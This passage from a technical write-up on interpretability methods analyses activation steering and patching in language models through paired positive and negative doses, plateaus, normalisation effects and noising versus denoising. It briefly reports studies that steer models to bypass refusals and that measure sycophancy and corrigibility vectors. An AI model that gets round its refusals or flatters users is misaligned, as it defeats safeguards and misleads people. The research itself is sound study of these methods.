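| 4 | 4.00 | −1.99 | 2.99 | 1.01 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 4.00 | −2.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

An experimenter who tried only a dose of 0.5 would conclude that the vector does nothing. One who used automatic differentiation could reach the same conclusion, because the exact slope at zero is 0.0009.

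The even-to-odd ratio can also mislead near a boundary. It is 0.99 at a dose of 2, because the positive push has reached its boundary and the negative push has not. It falls to 0.34 at a dose of 4.

### Attenuation across layers

An intervention of the same size can have very different effects at different layers. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added concept vectors to the activations of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and asked whether it had noticed an "injected thought". Averaged over five strengths, the vectors raised the logit for "YES" relative to "NO" by 1.65 at layer 0 and 0.49 at layer 4, and lowered it by 0.13 at layer 8. The shift was almost the same for unrelated factual questions, so it does not show that the model detected anything.

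Hahami and colleagues also compared the residual streams with and without the added vector. Over later layers, the cosine similarity between the two streams returned towards 1, and the component of their difference along the added vector shrank exponentially. They conclude that the network actively weakens the disturbance.

The cosine similarity is weak evidence for this, because it can rise even if the added vector stays intact. If an added vector of length 5, at right angles to the stream, persists while the stream grows from length 10 to 100, the similarity rises from 0.89 to 0.999. The shrinking projection is better evidence. Layers only add to the residual stream, so the projection can shrink only if later layers add something that points against the added vector. However, the projection doesn't measure any effect that has moved into other directions or to other token positions.

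### Linear growth at very small doses

One of Jaca and colleagues' results seems to conflict with the existence of plateaus. In the middle layers, above the rounding floor, the distance the activations moved was almost exactly proportional to the size of the push, growing as its power 0.993 ± 0.007. A push ten times as large moved them about 9.8 times as far.

A plateau is a range of doses where the response is small, whereas the exponent describes how fast the response grows. A smooth response with a slope of 0.0009 is nearly flat, but its exponent is 1 because it still doubles when a very small dose doubles. The exponent p in the study of feature-specific error correction is a different quantity, used to compare mixtures of directions in a fitted model that allows the response to grow with dose in any way.

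The two studies also used interventions of very different sizes. Jaca and colleagues used pushes with a total length of about 0.0004, less than a thousandth of a typical activation value in their model. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated activations by tens of degrees, and a 20-degree rotation moves an activation by 35 per cent of its length. In one of their examples, a rotation of that size towards the feminine end of the gender direction changed what the model wrote about a stranger.

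Jaca and colleagues found that small pushes grew rapidly in the first few layers, which is in some tension with the plateau studies' suggestion that networks suppress them. But Jaca and colleagues measured the absolute distance moved in any direction, whereas the plateau studies compare each response with the much larger response beyond the boundary. A push can grow in absolute terms and still be small compared with the response beyond the boundary.

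The two studies also applied their pushes at different points. Jaca and colleagues found that the movement shrank again in the last layers, closer to where the other study measured it. Settling the matter would require increasing the push along one direction in one model, from the rounding floor until it crosses a boundary, and reporting the slope as well as the exponent.

(Jaca and colleagues also use the word "plateau", but for the range of layers over which the disturbance stays about the same size.)

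### Doses that are too large

RMSNorm rescales the input to every later layer to a nearly fixed length, so a large push shrinks the original activation's share of that input. If an activation has length 10 and the push is at right angles to it, a push of length 10 reduces the original activation to 71 per cent of its normal strength after normalisation. A push of length 30 reduces it to 32 per cent, and a push of length 100 reduces it to 10 per cent.

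The limiting behaviour at large doses is calculated from the architecture, not measured. Later layers have bounded inputs and therefore bounded outputs, so a large enough push dominates the final residual stream at its own position. If the last normalisation is RMSNorm and the output layer adds no constants, reversing the push then flips the sign of every logit. A logit difference read at that position approaches some value m for positive doses and −m for negative doses, so the odd part approaches m and the even part approaches −y(0).

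If the difference between "Mary" and "John" started at 3, the even part would approach −3 at a large dose, whatever the vector represented. An even part close to −y(0) at such a dose therefore suggests that the intervention has erased the prompt's effect on the output.

Generated text usually becomes incoherent well before this limit, so perplexity is a useful check. Jaca and colleagues used a much stricter limit, rejecting any push that changed the first generated token. That suited their study of hidden differences between runs, but changing that token may be the goal of a steering experiment.

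### A ladder of paired doses

With only one pair of doses, researchers cannot tell a plateau from a vector with no effect, and with two doses of the same sign they can learn little about the shape of the curve. In the Llama translation experiment by Shih and colleagues, a straight line from zero to the result for the overlong vector would predict 0.032 of the reference gain at the natural length, nearly twice the 0.017 they measured. The response therefore grew faster than the dose overall, but it could have grown gradually or in one jump.

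A ladder of paired doses can separate these cases. Its parts are standard, but combining them in this way for activations is a proposal:

1. Scale v so that a dose of 1 matches the typical difference between real prompts along that direction. Record its length as a fraction of the activation's length.
2. Estimate the rounding error ε of the metric.
3. Measure y(0), then y(α) and y(−α) for doses that double from 1/64 to 4. This takes 19 runs for each prompt.
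4. Calculate the odd and even parts at each dose, and how fast each part grows when the dose doubles:

a = log₂ |O(2α) / O(α)|

b = log₂ |E(2α) / E(α)|

For a smooth response at small doses, the odd part grows as α and the even part as α², so a should be about 1 and b about 2. Other values point to other kinds of response:

| Odd exponent a | Even exponent b | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | About 2 | A smooth local response, so the slope and curvature estimates are reliable |
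| About 1 | About 1 | A corner very close to the starting point |
| About 3 | 2 or more | A slope close to zero, so the cubic term dominates the odd part |
| Well above 3 | Well above 3 | The edge of a plateau |
| About 0 | About 0 | Saturation |
| Erratic | Erratic | Rounding error |

In the made-up plateau, both exponents are about 6 between doses of 1 and 2, and close to 0 between 4 and 8. If the even part never rises above the rounding error, b is meaningless and the response is linear within the precision of the experiment.

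Rounding can change the odd part by up to ε and the even part by up to 2ε. If the odd part is ten times its possible error and the true exponent is 1, the measured exponent could be anywhere from 0.79 to 1.22. The test is not very useful when the odd part is smaller than that. With a slope and curvature of 1, the odd part in bfloat16 reaches ten times its possible error at a dose of 0.04, but the even part doesn't reach ten times its own possible error until a dose of 0.4. In float32, the even part reaches that level at a dose of 0.0015.

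The experimenter should calculate the exponents for each prompt before averaging. Suppose the responses to ten prompts each jump by 1, the first at a dose of 1, the second at 2, and so on up to 10. The average response rises by 0.1 at each of these doses, so it looks roughly linear even though none of the individual responses is.

Sweeney's study used a short ladder of this kind for changes to weights. Sweeney calculated a correction that should turn a model trained in one order into the model trained in the other order, then applied different multiples of it. If the response were linear, half the correction would close half the gap in loss, the full correction would close all of it, and twice the correction would overshoot and leave a gap of the original size. The fractions of the gap closed would then be 0.5, 1 and 0, and the typical results were about 0.5, 0.78 and −0.01. Applying the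 correction with the wrong sign should have doubled the gap, giving a fraction of −1, but the average was −1.21. Sweeney attributes the extra increase to stronger curvature on that side.

### When to stop

The experimenter can stop lowering the dose once two successive doublings give exponents close to 1 for the odd part and 2 for the even part. Any dose in that range is suitable for estimating the slope and curvature. If the odd part falls below about ten times ε before then, smaller doses will not help and the experiment needs higher precision.

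At the upper end, a flat response is not a reason to stop before the dose reaches the natural scale. Beyond that, reasonable stopping points are:

- perplexity rises above the range for ordinary prompts
- both exponents stay near zero for two doublings
- the even part approaches −y(0)
- the push reaches a maximum length chosen in advance

The experimenter should fix these limits before seeing the results. Otherwise they could easily stop at whichever dose gives the most attractive ratio. If no effect has appeared by the last dose, they can conclude only that the vector has no measurable effect up to that size, because a slightly larger dose might cross a boundary and have one.

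## Steering in both directions

### Asymmetry from the readout

Positive and negative doses rarely move a metric by equal amounts. The easiest possible cause to check is the metric itself. In the earlier example, the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" had no even part, but the probability of "Mary" had an even part of −0.039.

The sign of this even part depends on where the probability starts. If the starting probability is p and the dose changes the logit difference by α, the even part is approximately

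p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)α² / 2

This is negative when p is above 0.5, positive when p is below 0.5, and zero at 0.5. If the logit difference in that example had started at −2 instead of 2, the even part would have been +0.039. So if the even part changes sign between prompts that start with p above 0.5 and prompts that start with p below 0.5, the even part probably comes from the readout.

Converting each probability to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), removes this effect, but only if the experimenter converts before averaging. Suppose two prompts start with logit differences of 4 and 0, and steering moves both by 1 in either direction. Averaging the probabilities and then converting gives an odd part of 0.69 and an even part of 0.09, instead of the correct values of 1 and 0.

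Using another model as a judge can also make the response to steering look lopsided. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) steered language models while they wrote about one mathematical concept, using the vector for a broader concept that includes it (every metric space is a topological space, for example). In a seven-billion-parameter model, the broader concept's name appeared 0.51 times per 100 words without steering. Adding the vector at 0.36 times the typical activation length raised the rate to 0.69, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.43. The odd part of the response is 0.13 and the even part is 0.05, so the response mostly reversed when the vector's sign was flipped.

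A judge model compared the steered texts with the unsteered ones. It scored the subtraction at −0.18 but did not detect the addition. By this measure, the odd and even parts of the effect are about the same size, and the vector seems to work in only one direction. Random directions scored −0.11, so much of the drop may be unrelated to the concept.

### When the starting point favours one side

Success rates may not show how far each intervention moved the output. In *Continuous-Depth Transformers with Learned Control Dynamics*, Jemley (2026) built a 30-million-parameter model with an extra input, u, that controls sentiment, and trained part of the network to complete "The movie was" with "good" when u is 1 and "bad" when u is −1. It succeeded with probabilities of 98.0 per cent for "good" and 88.1 per cent for "bad", which suggests that the negative setting is weaker.

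| Control u | Probability of "good" | Probability of "bad" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 0.2% | 6.2 |
| 0 | 91.4% | 3.3% | 3.3 |
| −1 | 0.2% | 88.1% | −6.1 |

The last column, calculated here from the rounded probabilities, shows the opposite. The model already favoured "good", so the positive setting had to raise the logit difference by only 2.9, while the negative setting lowered it by 9.4. Jemley also attributes the unequal success rates to this initial preference.

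The odd part of the logit difference is 6.1 and the even part is −3.3, so converting to logits does not remove the asymmetry here, although it did for "Mary" and "John". The end points are nearly symmetric around zero instead of around the starting value, which makes the even part close to −y(0). The likelier explanation is that training rewarded high confidence in "good" at one setting and in "bad" at the other, although a very large steering dose would produce the same pattern by erasing the effect of the prompt.

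### A theory of steering strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive how several metrics should change with the dose. They use a simplified model with these assumptions:

- Each concept is a separate set of tokens, such as lowercase or capital letters, and each prompt contains tokens from only one concept.
- A token is more likely to come next if it belongs to the same concept as the prompt. Nothing else about the prompt matters.
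- The model represents each prompt with a freely chosen vector and converts it to logits with a single matrix. It has no later layers and no normalisation.
- The model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.

The steering vector is a difference of means. For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability after the positive prompts minus its average log-probability after the negative prompts. Steering at dose α then multiplies each token's probability by e^(αM(z)) and rescales the results so that they add to 1:

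p_α(z) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) e^(αM(z′))

The logit difference between any two tokens changes by α times the difference in their M values. This change is linear in α, so its even part is zero. In this model, any even part in a probability comes from converting logits to probabilities.

Suppose a model can continue a sentence with "joyful", "fine" or "gloomy", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that M for a joy vector is 1, 0 and −1. The formula gives:

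| Metric | Dose −1 | Dose 0 | Dose 1 | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, "joyful" minus "gloomy" | −1.08 | 0.92 | 2.92 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Probability of "joyful" | 0.179 | 0.500 | 0.784 | 0.303 | −0.018 |
| Probability of "fine" | 0.292 | 0.300 | 0.173 | −0.059 | −0.067 |
| Increase in cross-entropy | 0.327 | 0 | 0.250 | −0.039 | 0.288 |

The probability of "fine" falls in both directions because probability shifts to "joyful" at positive doses and to "gloomy" at negative ones. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens follow this pattern, with their probability rising to a single peak and then falling as the dose increases. An experimenter who measured only the probability of "fine" could mistake this shift between words for damage to the model.

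### The concept response

For a whole concept, the relevant quantity is the total probability P of its tokens. If L(α) is the log-odds of the concept against all other tokens, then

P(α) = 1/2 + tanh(L(α)/2) / 2

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of the target concept always rises with the dose, because in their model M is positive for every token in the target concept and zero or negative for every other token.

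The tanh function is odd, but the response to steering may not be. The response is exactly odd if L is a straight line and the concept starts with a probability of 0.5. If the concept starts at 0.9, its probability can fall much further than it can rise, so the response has an even part. L also depends on the prompt and can be curved. At small doses, though, the linear term dominates, so the theory predicts a mostly odd concept effect.

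### The performance cost

Cross-entropy measures how poorly a model predicts text. It is the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next, and perplexity is its exponential. For one prompt in the simplified model, the change in cross-entropy is

ΔCE(α) = log E[e^(αM)] − αE[M]

where E[…] is an average over next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The first term expands to αE[M] + α²Var(M)/2 + …, where Var(M) is the variance of M. Subtracting αE[M] cancels the linear term and leaves

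ΔCE(α) = α²Var(M)/2 + …

A variance cannot be negative, so a small dose in either direction worsens the predictions or leaves them unchanged. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove this for the average over the training set. It holds because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy on its training data, and a curve is flat at its minimum.

At small doses, the cost is therefore mostly even, while the concept effect is mostly odd. Halving a small dose roughly halves the concept effect and quarters the cost. The next term in the expansion, which is proportional to α³ times the skewness of M, makes the cost differ between the two directions. In the example, the cost is 0.250 in one direction and 0.327 in the other.

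The linear term cancels only if the test text has the same statistics as the text the model learned from. On other text, the slope of the cross-entropy at zero dose is the average of M under the model's probabilities minus M's average in the test text. If the sentence in the example always continued with "joyful", the slope would be 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, so a small positive dose would improve the predictions and a negative dose would worsen them.

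### Large doses and experimental results

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove the large-dose limit calculated earlier from the architecture for transformers with normalisation. If the experimenter steers every token position, the logits approach values that don't depend on the prompt. Cross-entropy therefore levels off instead of rising indefinitely, though it may level off at different values for positive and negative doses.

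Tests of the theory covered eleven models with up to eight billion parameters and twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. Cross-entropy was measured on a million tokens of web text. In every model, the curve of cross-entropy against dose was U-shaped near zero and flattened at large doses in both directions.

The results for concepts were less consistent. For each dose, Taimeskhanov and colleagues generated 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and asked a judge model whether the concept was present. Most of the curves were S-shaped. Easier concepts such as joy gave cleaner curves than lying, and steering in early layers worked less well.

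In one exception, steering a small Gemma model towards evil made the judge's score rise, dip and then rise again, because the judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Giving the judge stricter instructions removed most of the early rise.

The experiments support the predicted shapes, but they did not measure how much of each response was odd or even. A U-shaped curve can still have a small slope at its centre, especially since real models are not perfectly trained and the web text was not their exact training data.

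### Vectors that steer the wrong way

A vector can have a strong odd effect with the wrong sign. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* looked for such vectors in the outputs of attention heads, the separate units within an attention module. It covers three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and five concepts: refusal, truthfulness, wealth-seeking, myopia (a preference for immediate rewards) and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction).

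The experiment first selected heads whose difference-of-means vector separated positive from negative examples well. It then steered each head at more than 40 doses between −200 and 200, discarding doses at which the answers became invalid or more than 80 per cent of them were the same option. In a Qwen model, one vector for wealth-seeking ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 97 per cent of the time. But adding it steadily reduced wealth-seeking answers, and subtracting it increased them.

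For each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* selected three inverted vectors and three regular ones on one set of questions, then measured them again on another. Many of the inverted vectors kept a strong effect in the wrong direction. Because the selected vectors were the strongest cases, the experiment shows that inverted vectors exist but doesn't measure how common they are.

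The paper's measure of effect size can be positive even when steering in either direction lowers the score. For an inverted vector, the measure is the highest score at any dose from the negative limit to zero, minus the lowest score at any dose from zero to the positive limit. If the score fell by 0.3 in both directions, this measure and the matching one for a regular vector would both be 0.3. The paper avoids most such cases by also requiring a rank correlation of −0.5 or lower between dose and score.

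The effect appears inside the network before it generates any text. Adding an inverted vector typically moved the activations in later heads towards examples without the concept, while adding a regular vector moved them towards examples with it. Classifying vectors by the direction of this movement was 82 per cent accurate. The paper used this classification to improve Inference-Time Intervention, a method that steers many heads at once with the same sign. Reversing the sign for heads classified as inverted improved the results in 27 of 30 comparisons.

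Reversing the sign of a steering vector helps only when the response is mostly an odd function of steering strength, meaning that opposite signs have opposite effects. If both signs move the behaviour the wrong way, the experimenter needs a different vector or a weaker intervention.

### Capability tests with both signs

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 ways of controlling a model and found that some low-strength interventions improved scores on tests unrelated to the target concept. The improvement may have depended on the steering direction, or any small disturbance may have had the same effect.

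The main comparison used only positive doses, so a further test used both signs on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. The model answered MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Reversing the vectors eliminated some of the gains and turned others into losses.

If reversing the dose turns a gain of one percentage point into a loss of one point, the response is purely odd. If accuracy instead returns to its unsteered value, the odd and even parts are both half a point. Chance could also produce this second outcome. If researchers select vectors that did well at a positive dose, some of the gains will be luck and will not appear at the negative dose.

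Yang and colleagues conclude that the concepts interact with the abilities the test measures. This is consistent with the theory that steering lowers performance equally in both directions, because that theory applies to cross-entropy on text like the training data. A model's accuracy on MMLU is not at its maximum, so a small step in the right direction can improve it.

### Responses that fall in both directions

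In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) found a clearer even effect on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever they say. They gave two models 300 philosophical questions in which the user had already stated an opinion. They measured the log-probability of the answer that matched the user's opinion minus that of the other answer. They steered with vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge, and used random vectors for comparison.

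In a Qwen model, ten random vectors lowered the metric by an average of 0.76 at a dose of 200 and by 1.10 at −200. The average even part is therefore −0.93 and the average odd part only 0.17. We would expect a small average odd part from random directions, because a vector and its opposite are equally likely, so their odd effects cancel on average. The unsteered model sided with the user 84 per cent of the time, and a disturbance that weakened this preference would lower the metric whichever way it pointed.

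The role vectors and a vector built for sycophancy also lowered the metric, but by only 1 to 1.7 standard deviations more than random vectors at the same dose. Part of their effect may therefore be general disruption. In a Gemma model, random vectors had almost no effect, so the role vectors stood out more.

Kelkar and colleagues expected agreeable roles such as Peacekeeper to increase sycophancy, but in Gemma the average increase was only 0.031. This result does not test whether reversing a vector reverses its effect, because the Peacekeeper vector is not the negative of the Skeptic vector. As they varied the sign and size of a single vector, the metric did not always move steadily in one direction. Adding the Scientist vector reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen subtracting it did.

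### Steerability slopes

The steerability score, which Tan and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the closest published practice to a paired design. Braun (2025) used it in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* to rank 36 behaviours in a seven-billion-parameter Llama model. Each test question had one answer that matched the behaviour and one that did not, and the metric was the difference between the two answers' logits.

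Braun averaged the metric over the test questions at doses of −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, then fitted a straight line. The slope of the line is the steerability score. Because the doses are balanced around zero, the formula for a least-squares slope reduces to

S = [0.5 × O(0.5) + O(1) + 1.5 × O(1.5)] / 3.5

When the doses are balanced around zero, the even part of the response does not affect the fitted slope. The response α − 0.4α² has a slope of 1, the same as a straight line with no curvature. The response −0.4α² has a slope of zero, even though steering in either direction lowers the metric. On an unbalanced grid, the even part does affect the slope. For example, doses of only 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 would give α − 0.4α² a slope of 0.4.

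The score is also a weighted average of the central differences O(α)/α. The largest dose receives 64 per cent of the weight, the middle dose 29 per cent and the smallest 7 per cent. If the response levels off before a dose of 1.5, the score underestimates the slope near zero.

Researchers who have calculated a steerability score already have the data they need for the even part. They can calculate E at each of the three dose sizes, or subtract the measured y(0) from the fitted line's height at zero dose. The difference equals two sevenths of the sum of the three even parts. If the even part is −0.4α², the line passes 0.4 below y(0). Researchers could report this difference alongside the slope.

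### Examples that move the wrong way

An average slope can hide individual questions that respond in the opposite direction, so Braun also reports the fraction of questions for which steering lowers the metric compared with no steering, using a dose of 1 by default. Tan and colleagues had found many such cases. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* reports that they made up 3 to 50 per cent of examples, depending on the model, dataset and layer.

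This fraction uses only the positive dose, so it depends on the sum of the odd and even parts. These made-up examples show how it can mislead:

| Odd part | Even part | Response to +1 | Response to −1 | Counts as wrong-way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.8 | Yes |
| −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | No |

In the top row, the vector works backwards. In the middle row, its odd effect has the right sign, but a larger even effect outweighs it. The bottom row counts as a success even though the negative dose works better. Measuring the response to −1 for each question would distinguish these cases, but it would require one more run.

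The answer format causes some wrong-way examples. Tan and colleagues found that models favour particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", even when the training examples are balanced. Suppose a vector raises the logit for "B" regardless of the question. Steering will then look successful when "B" is the matching answer and backwards when "A" is. Both responses are odd, meaning they change sign when the vector does, but swapping the answer letters would expose the problem.

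Braun suggests that steering is unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for curvature by comparing the straight-line distance between pairs of activations with the distance along a surface fitted to the data. For many pairs the path along the surface was much longer, and the difference varied between concepts. Some of the extra length may come from the method, which deliberately lengthens paths through regions where the fitted surface is uncertain.

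Curvature in the set of real activations would produce an even effect. Suppose real activations lie on a circle of radius 10, and the steering vector points along the circle's tangent. A step of 5 in either direction ends 1.18 outside the circle. If leaving the circle damages the output, both signs will damage it equally. Raval and colleagues report better control when steering along curved paths than along straight ones, but they did not test this explanation with paired positive and negative doses.

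### Potency and efficacy

Pharmacologists distinguish a drug's potency, which describes the dose needed for a given effect, from its efficacy, the largest effect it can produce. The same distinction applies to steering vectors. A vector that has a weak effect at one dose may need a larger dose, or its effect may be weak at any dose.

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) shows that a single ratio can hide this difference. Researchers usually choose a steering dose in ordinary chat, but developers also use models as agents, which call tools and work through several steps. Earlier work divided steering's effect in the agent setting by its effect in chat at the same dose. A ratio above 1 suggested that the agent setting amplified steering, and a ratio below 1 that it weakened steering.

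Pinto measured the effect over a range of doses in both settings and fitted an S-shaped curve to each. The midpoint is the dose at which the curve is halfway between its two levels. In some experiments the aim was to induce a behaviour, and in others it was to bypass refusals. Each model has its own dose units, so only the two midpoints within a row are comparable:

| Model and aim | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as agent | Range of the effect ratio |
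|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce | 4.8 | 5.9 | 0.07 to 1.11 |
| OLMo-2-7B, bypass | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.59 to 3.88 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.91 to 2.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bypass | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.87 to 2.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.84 to 10.05 |

In all five cases, the ratio was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others, so whether the agent setting seemed to amplify or weaken steering depended on the dose. The ratio can also be nearly the same when the underlying changes are opposite. It was 1.00 for Llama at a dose of 9 and 1.04 for the larger Qwen model at a dose of 53 when inducing the behaviour, yet Llama needed a larger dose as an agent and Qwen a smaller one. The result for Llama is less certain, because its confidence interval includes zero under a stricter rule for excluding doses.

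A change in potency alone can make the ratio vary widely with dose. Suppose the effect at dose α is α²/(α² + m²), where the midpoint m is 20 in chat and 10 when the model acts as an agent. The ratio is 3.4 at a dose of 5 and 1.2 at a dose of 40, although the maximum effect is the same in both settings. But the ratio never falls below 1, so the crossings in the table require some other difference between the curves. Pinto also rejects a sideways shift in three of the five cases.

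Large doses can create a false midpoint. When Pinto steered an OLMo agent to induce the behaviour, the response reached 0.995 at a dose of 30, then fell to about zero at 43 as the text became incoherent. Fitting the curve to this drop gave a midpoint of 37, which implied that the agent needed a much larger dose than chat. The dose at which the response first reached half its maximum suggested the opposite. Pinto excluded this case from the conclusions.

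Adding a vector can also require a different dose from subtracting it. In Gangloff's smaller model, subtracting the vector of a broader concept began to have a consistent effect at 0.24 times the typical activation length, while adding it required 0.36. The text became incoherent above 0.55 for both signs. A paired test at 0.3 would have found an effect only when subtracting, while a test at 0.5 would have found one for both signs. In a larger model, both signs worked from 0.15 to 0.55.

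We propose extending Pinto's approach to opposite signs by fitting the positive and negative sides of the dose curve separately. In the earlier made-up example with an activation plateau, the positive side has its midpoint at a dose of 2 and levels off at a response of 4, while the negative side has its midpoint at −3 and levels off at −2. The positive side is therefore both more potent and more efficacious, which the even-to-odd ratio at a single dose cannot show. The fits should use only doses at which the text remains coherent.

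### Matching response patterns to causes

Each pattern has several possible causes, and telling most of them apart requires another run or a different metric. Most of the tests are standard, but using them to explain the odd and even parts is a proposal.

| Pattern | Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Odd, expected direction | The vector controls the intended behaviour | Repeat with new prompts and a different metric |
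| | Another property reverses along with the concept | Steer with a vector for that property alone |
| Odd, wrong direction | The vector is inverted | Check that the sign stays the same at small doses and on new prompts, then reverse it |
| | The vector favours an answer letter | Swap the letters |
| Even | Any disturbance of this size changes the output | Use random vectors of the same length with both signs |
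| | The metric starts near its maximum or minimum | Use log-odds, or prompts that start near the middle |
| | Both doses leave a curved region of normal activations | Use smaller doses or a curved path |
| Mixed | Probabilities or judge scores distort the response | Calculate the parts from logits for each prompt |
| | One sign needs a larger dose | Raise the dose and see whether the weaker side catches up |
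| | The two doses change the activation's length unequally | Repeat with the vector at right angles to the activation |
| | The dose erases the starting preference | Vary y(0) between prompts and see whether the even part follows −y(0) |
| Flat | The dose is still within an activation plateau | Increase the dose in both directions |
| | Different prompts respond in opposite directions | Calculate the parts for each prompt before averaging |
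| | Rounding hides the response | Repeat at higher precision |
| | The vector has no effect on this metric | Test the full range of coherent doses, then try another metric |

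## Patching in both directions between clean and corrupted runs

An experimenter can patch in either direction, copying a corrupted activation into the clean run or a clean activation into the corrupted run. The two patches change the activation by equal and opposite amounts. But they start from different states of the network, so they are not an opposite-sign pair in the way that two steering doses are.

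### Noising and denoising one attention head

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The logit for the correct name exceeded that for the other name by an average of 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences.

The model has 144 attention heads, and Wang and colleagues traced most of the behaviour to 26 of them. Some of these heads detect that "John" is repeated. S-Inhibition heads pass that information on, and Name Mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output. The corrupted prompt has the same structure but three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The metric is still the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

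To noise a head, the experimenter replaces its output in the clean run with its output from the corrupted run, as in the earlier Colosseum example. The noising effect is the resulting fall in the metric.

Denoising goes the other way:

1. Run the clean prompt and save the head's output.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the metric.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again with the saved output in place, and let the later layers recompute.
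4. Subtract the corrupted metric from the new one. The rise is the denoising effect.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether an activation is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether the activation is sufficient to restore it. They warn that the two are not symmetric. Even so, the software library *reward-lens* (2026) uses noising by default and labels denoising "the symmetric choice".

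### Why the two patches are not a ± pair

Let δ be the head's clean activation minus its corrupted one. Noising subtracts δ from the clean activation in a clean run, and denoising adds δ to the corrupted activation in a corrupted run. The two interventions therefore differ in the head's starting activation and the state of the rest of the network as well as in sign, so a difference in the size of their effects can't be attributed to sign alone.

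If an experimenter treated the two patches as a ± pair anyway, the odd part would be the average of the noising and denoising effects, and the even part would be half the denoising effect minus half the noising effect. A nonzero even part would look like curvature in the response to the head, but it might come entirely from the change in the rest of the network.

### Four runs from two switches

The two experiments together use four runs, one for each combination of two switches. One switch sets the component to its clean or corrupted activation, and the other does the same for everything else. If a is the clean prompt, a' the corrupted prompt and M the component, then Y(a, M(a')) is the metric when the prompt is clean but the component has its corrupted activation.

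| | Everything else clean | Everything else corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Component clean | Y(a) | Y(a', M(a)) |
| Component corrupted | Y(a, M(a')) | Y(a') |

"Everything else" excludes the effects of the patch itself, since later layers still respond to the component's new activation. The two effects are

noising = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'))

denoising = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')

Subtracting the denoising effect from the noising effect gives the interaction:

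interaction = Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')

Averaging them gives

[Y(a) + Y(a', M(a))] / 2 − [Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')] / 2

The average metric with the component clean minus the average with it corrupted is what statisticians call the component's main effect in a two-by-two design, as *Causal inference from 2ᵏ factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (2012) explains. Apart from constant factors, the main effect and the interaction are the signed sums that physicists use for switch-parity channels. Some sources, including course notes from Purdue University, halve the interaction, so reported values may differ by a factor of two depending on the definition.

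For example, suppose the four runs give these logit differences:

| | Everything else clean | Everything else corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Component clean | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Component corrupted | 2.5 | 0.0 |

The noising effect is 1.5, the denoising effect is 0.5, the interaction is 1.0 and the main effect is 1.0. The clean and corrupted runs differ by 4.0. The component alone accounts for 0.5 of this, everything else alone accounts for 2.5, and the remaining 1.0 appears only when both are clean. The noising effect includes all of that 1.0, the main effect includes half and the denoising effect includes none.

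The noising and denoising effects each contain an opposite-sign pair. The clean and corrupted activations lie δ/2 on either side of their midpoint, so with everything else fixed, the noising effect is twice the odd part of the response around that midpoint. The denoising effect is the same measurement with the rest of the network corrupted. This follows from the definitions, but using it to analyse patching is a proposal.

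### The AND/OR explanation

Heimersheim and Nanda used logic gates to explain why noising and denoising can give different results. Suppose a behaviour depends on two components, A and B. If the behaviour needs both (an AND gate), corrupting A breaks it, but restoring A alone doesn't bring it back. If either is enough (an OR gate), corrupting A alone has no effect, but restoring A alone brings the behaviour back. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) added a third case, in which the components' contributions sum.

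| How A and B combine | Both clean | Only A clean | Only B clean | Neither clean | Noising A | Denoising A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The results of noising and denoising also depend on a component's position in the network. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Noising finds the head, the neuron and the word embeddings. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean activation already contains the results of the earlier steps. A component can therefore have a large denoising effect even if it normally depends on earlier components.

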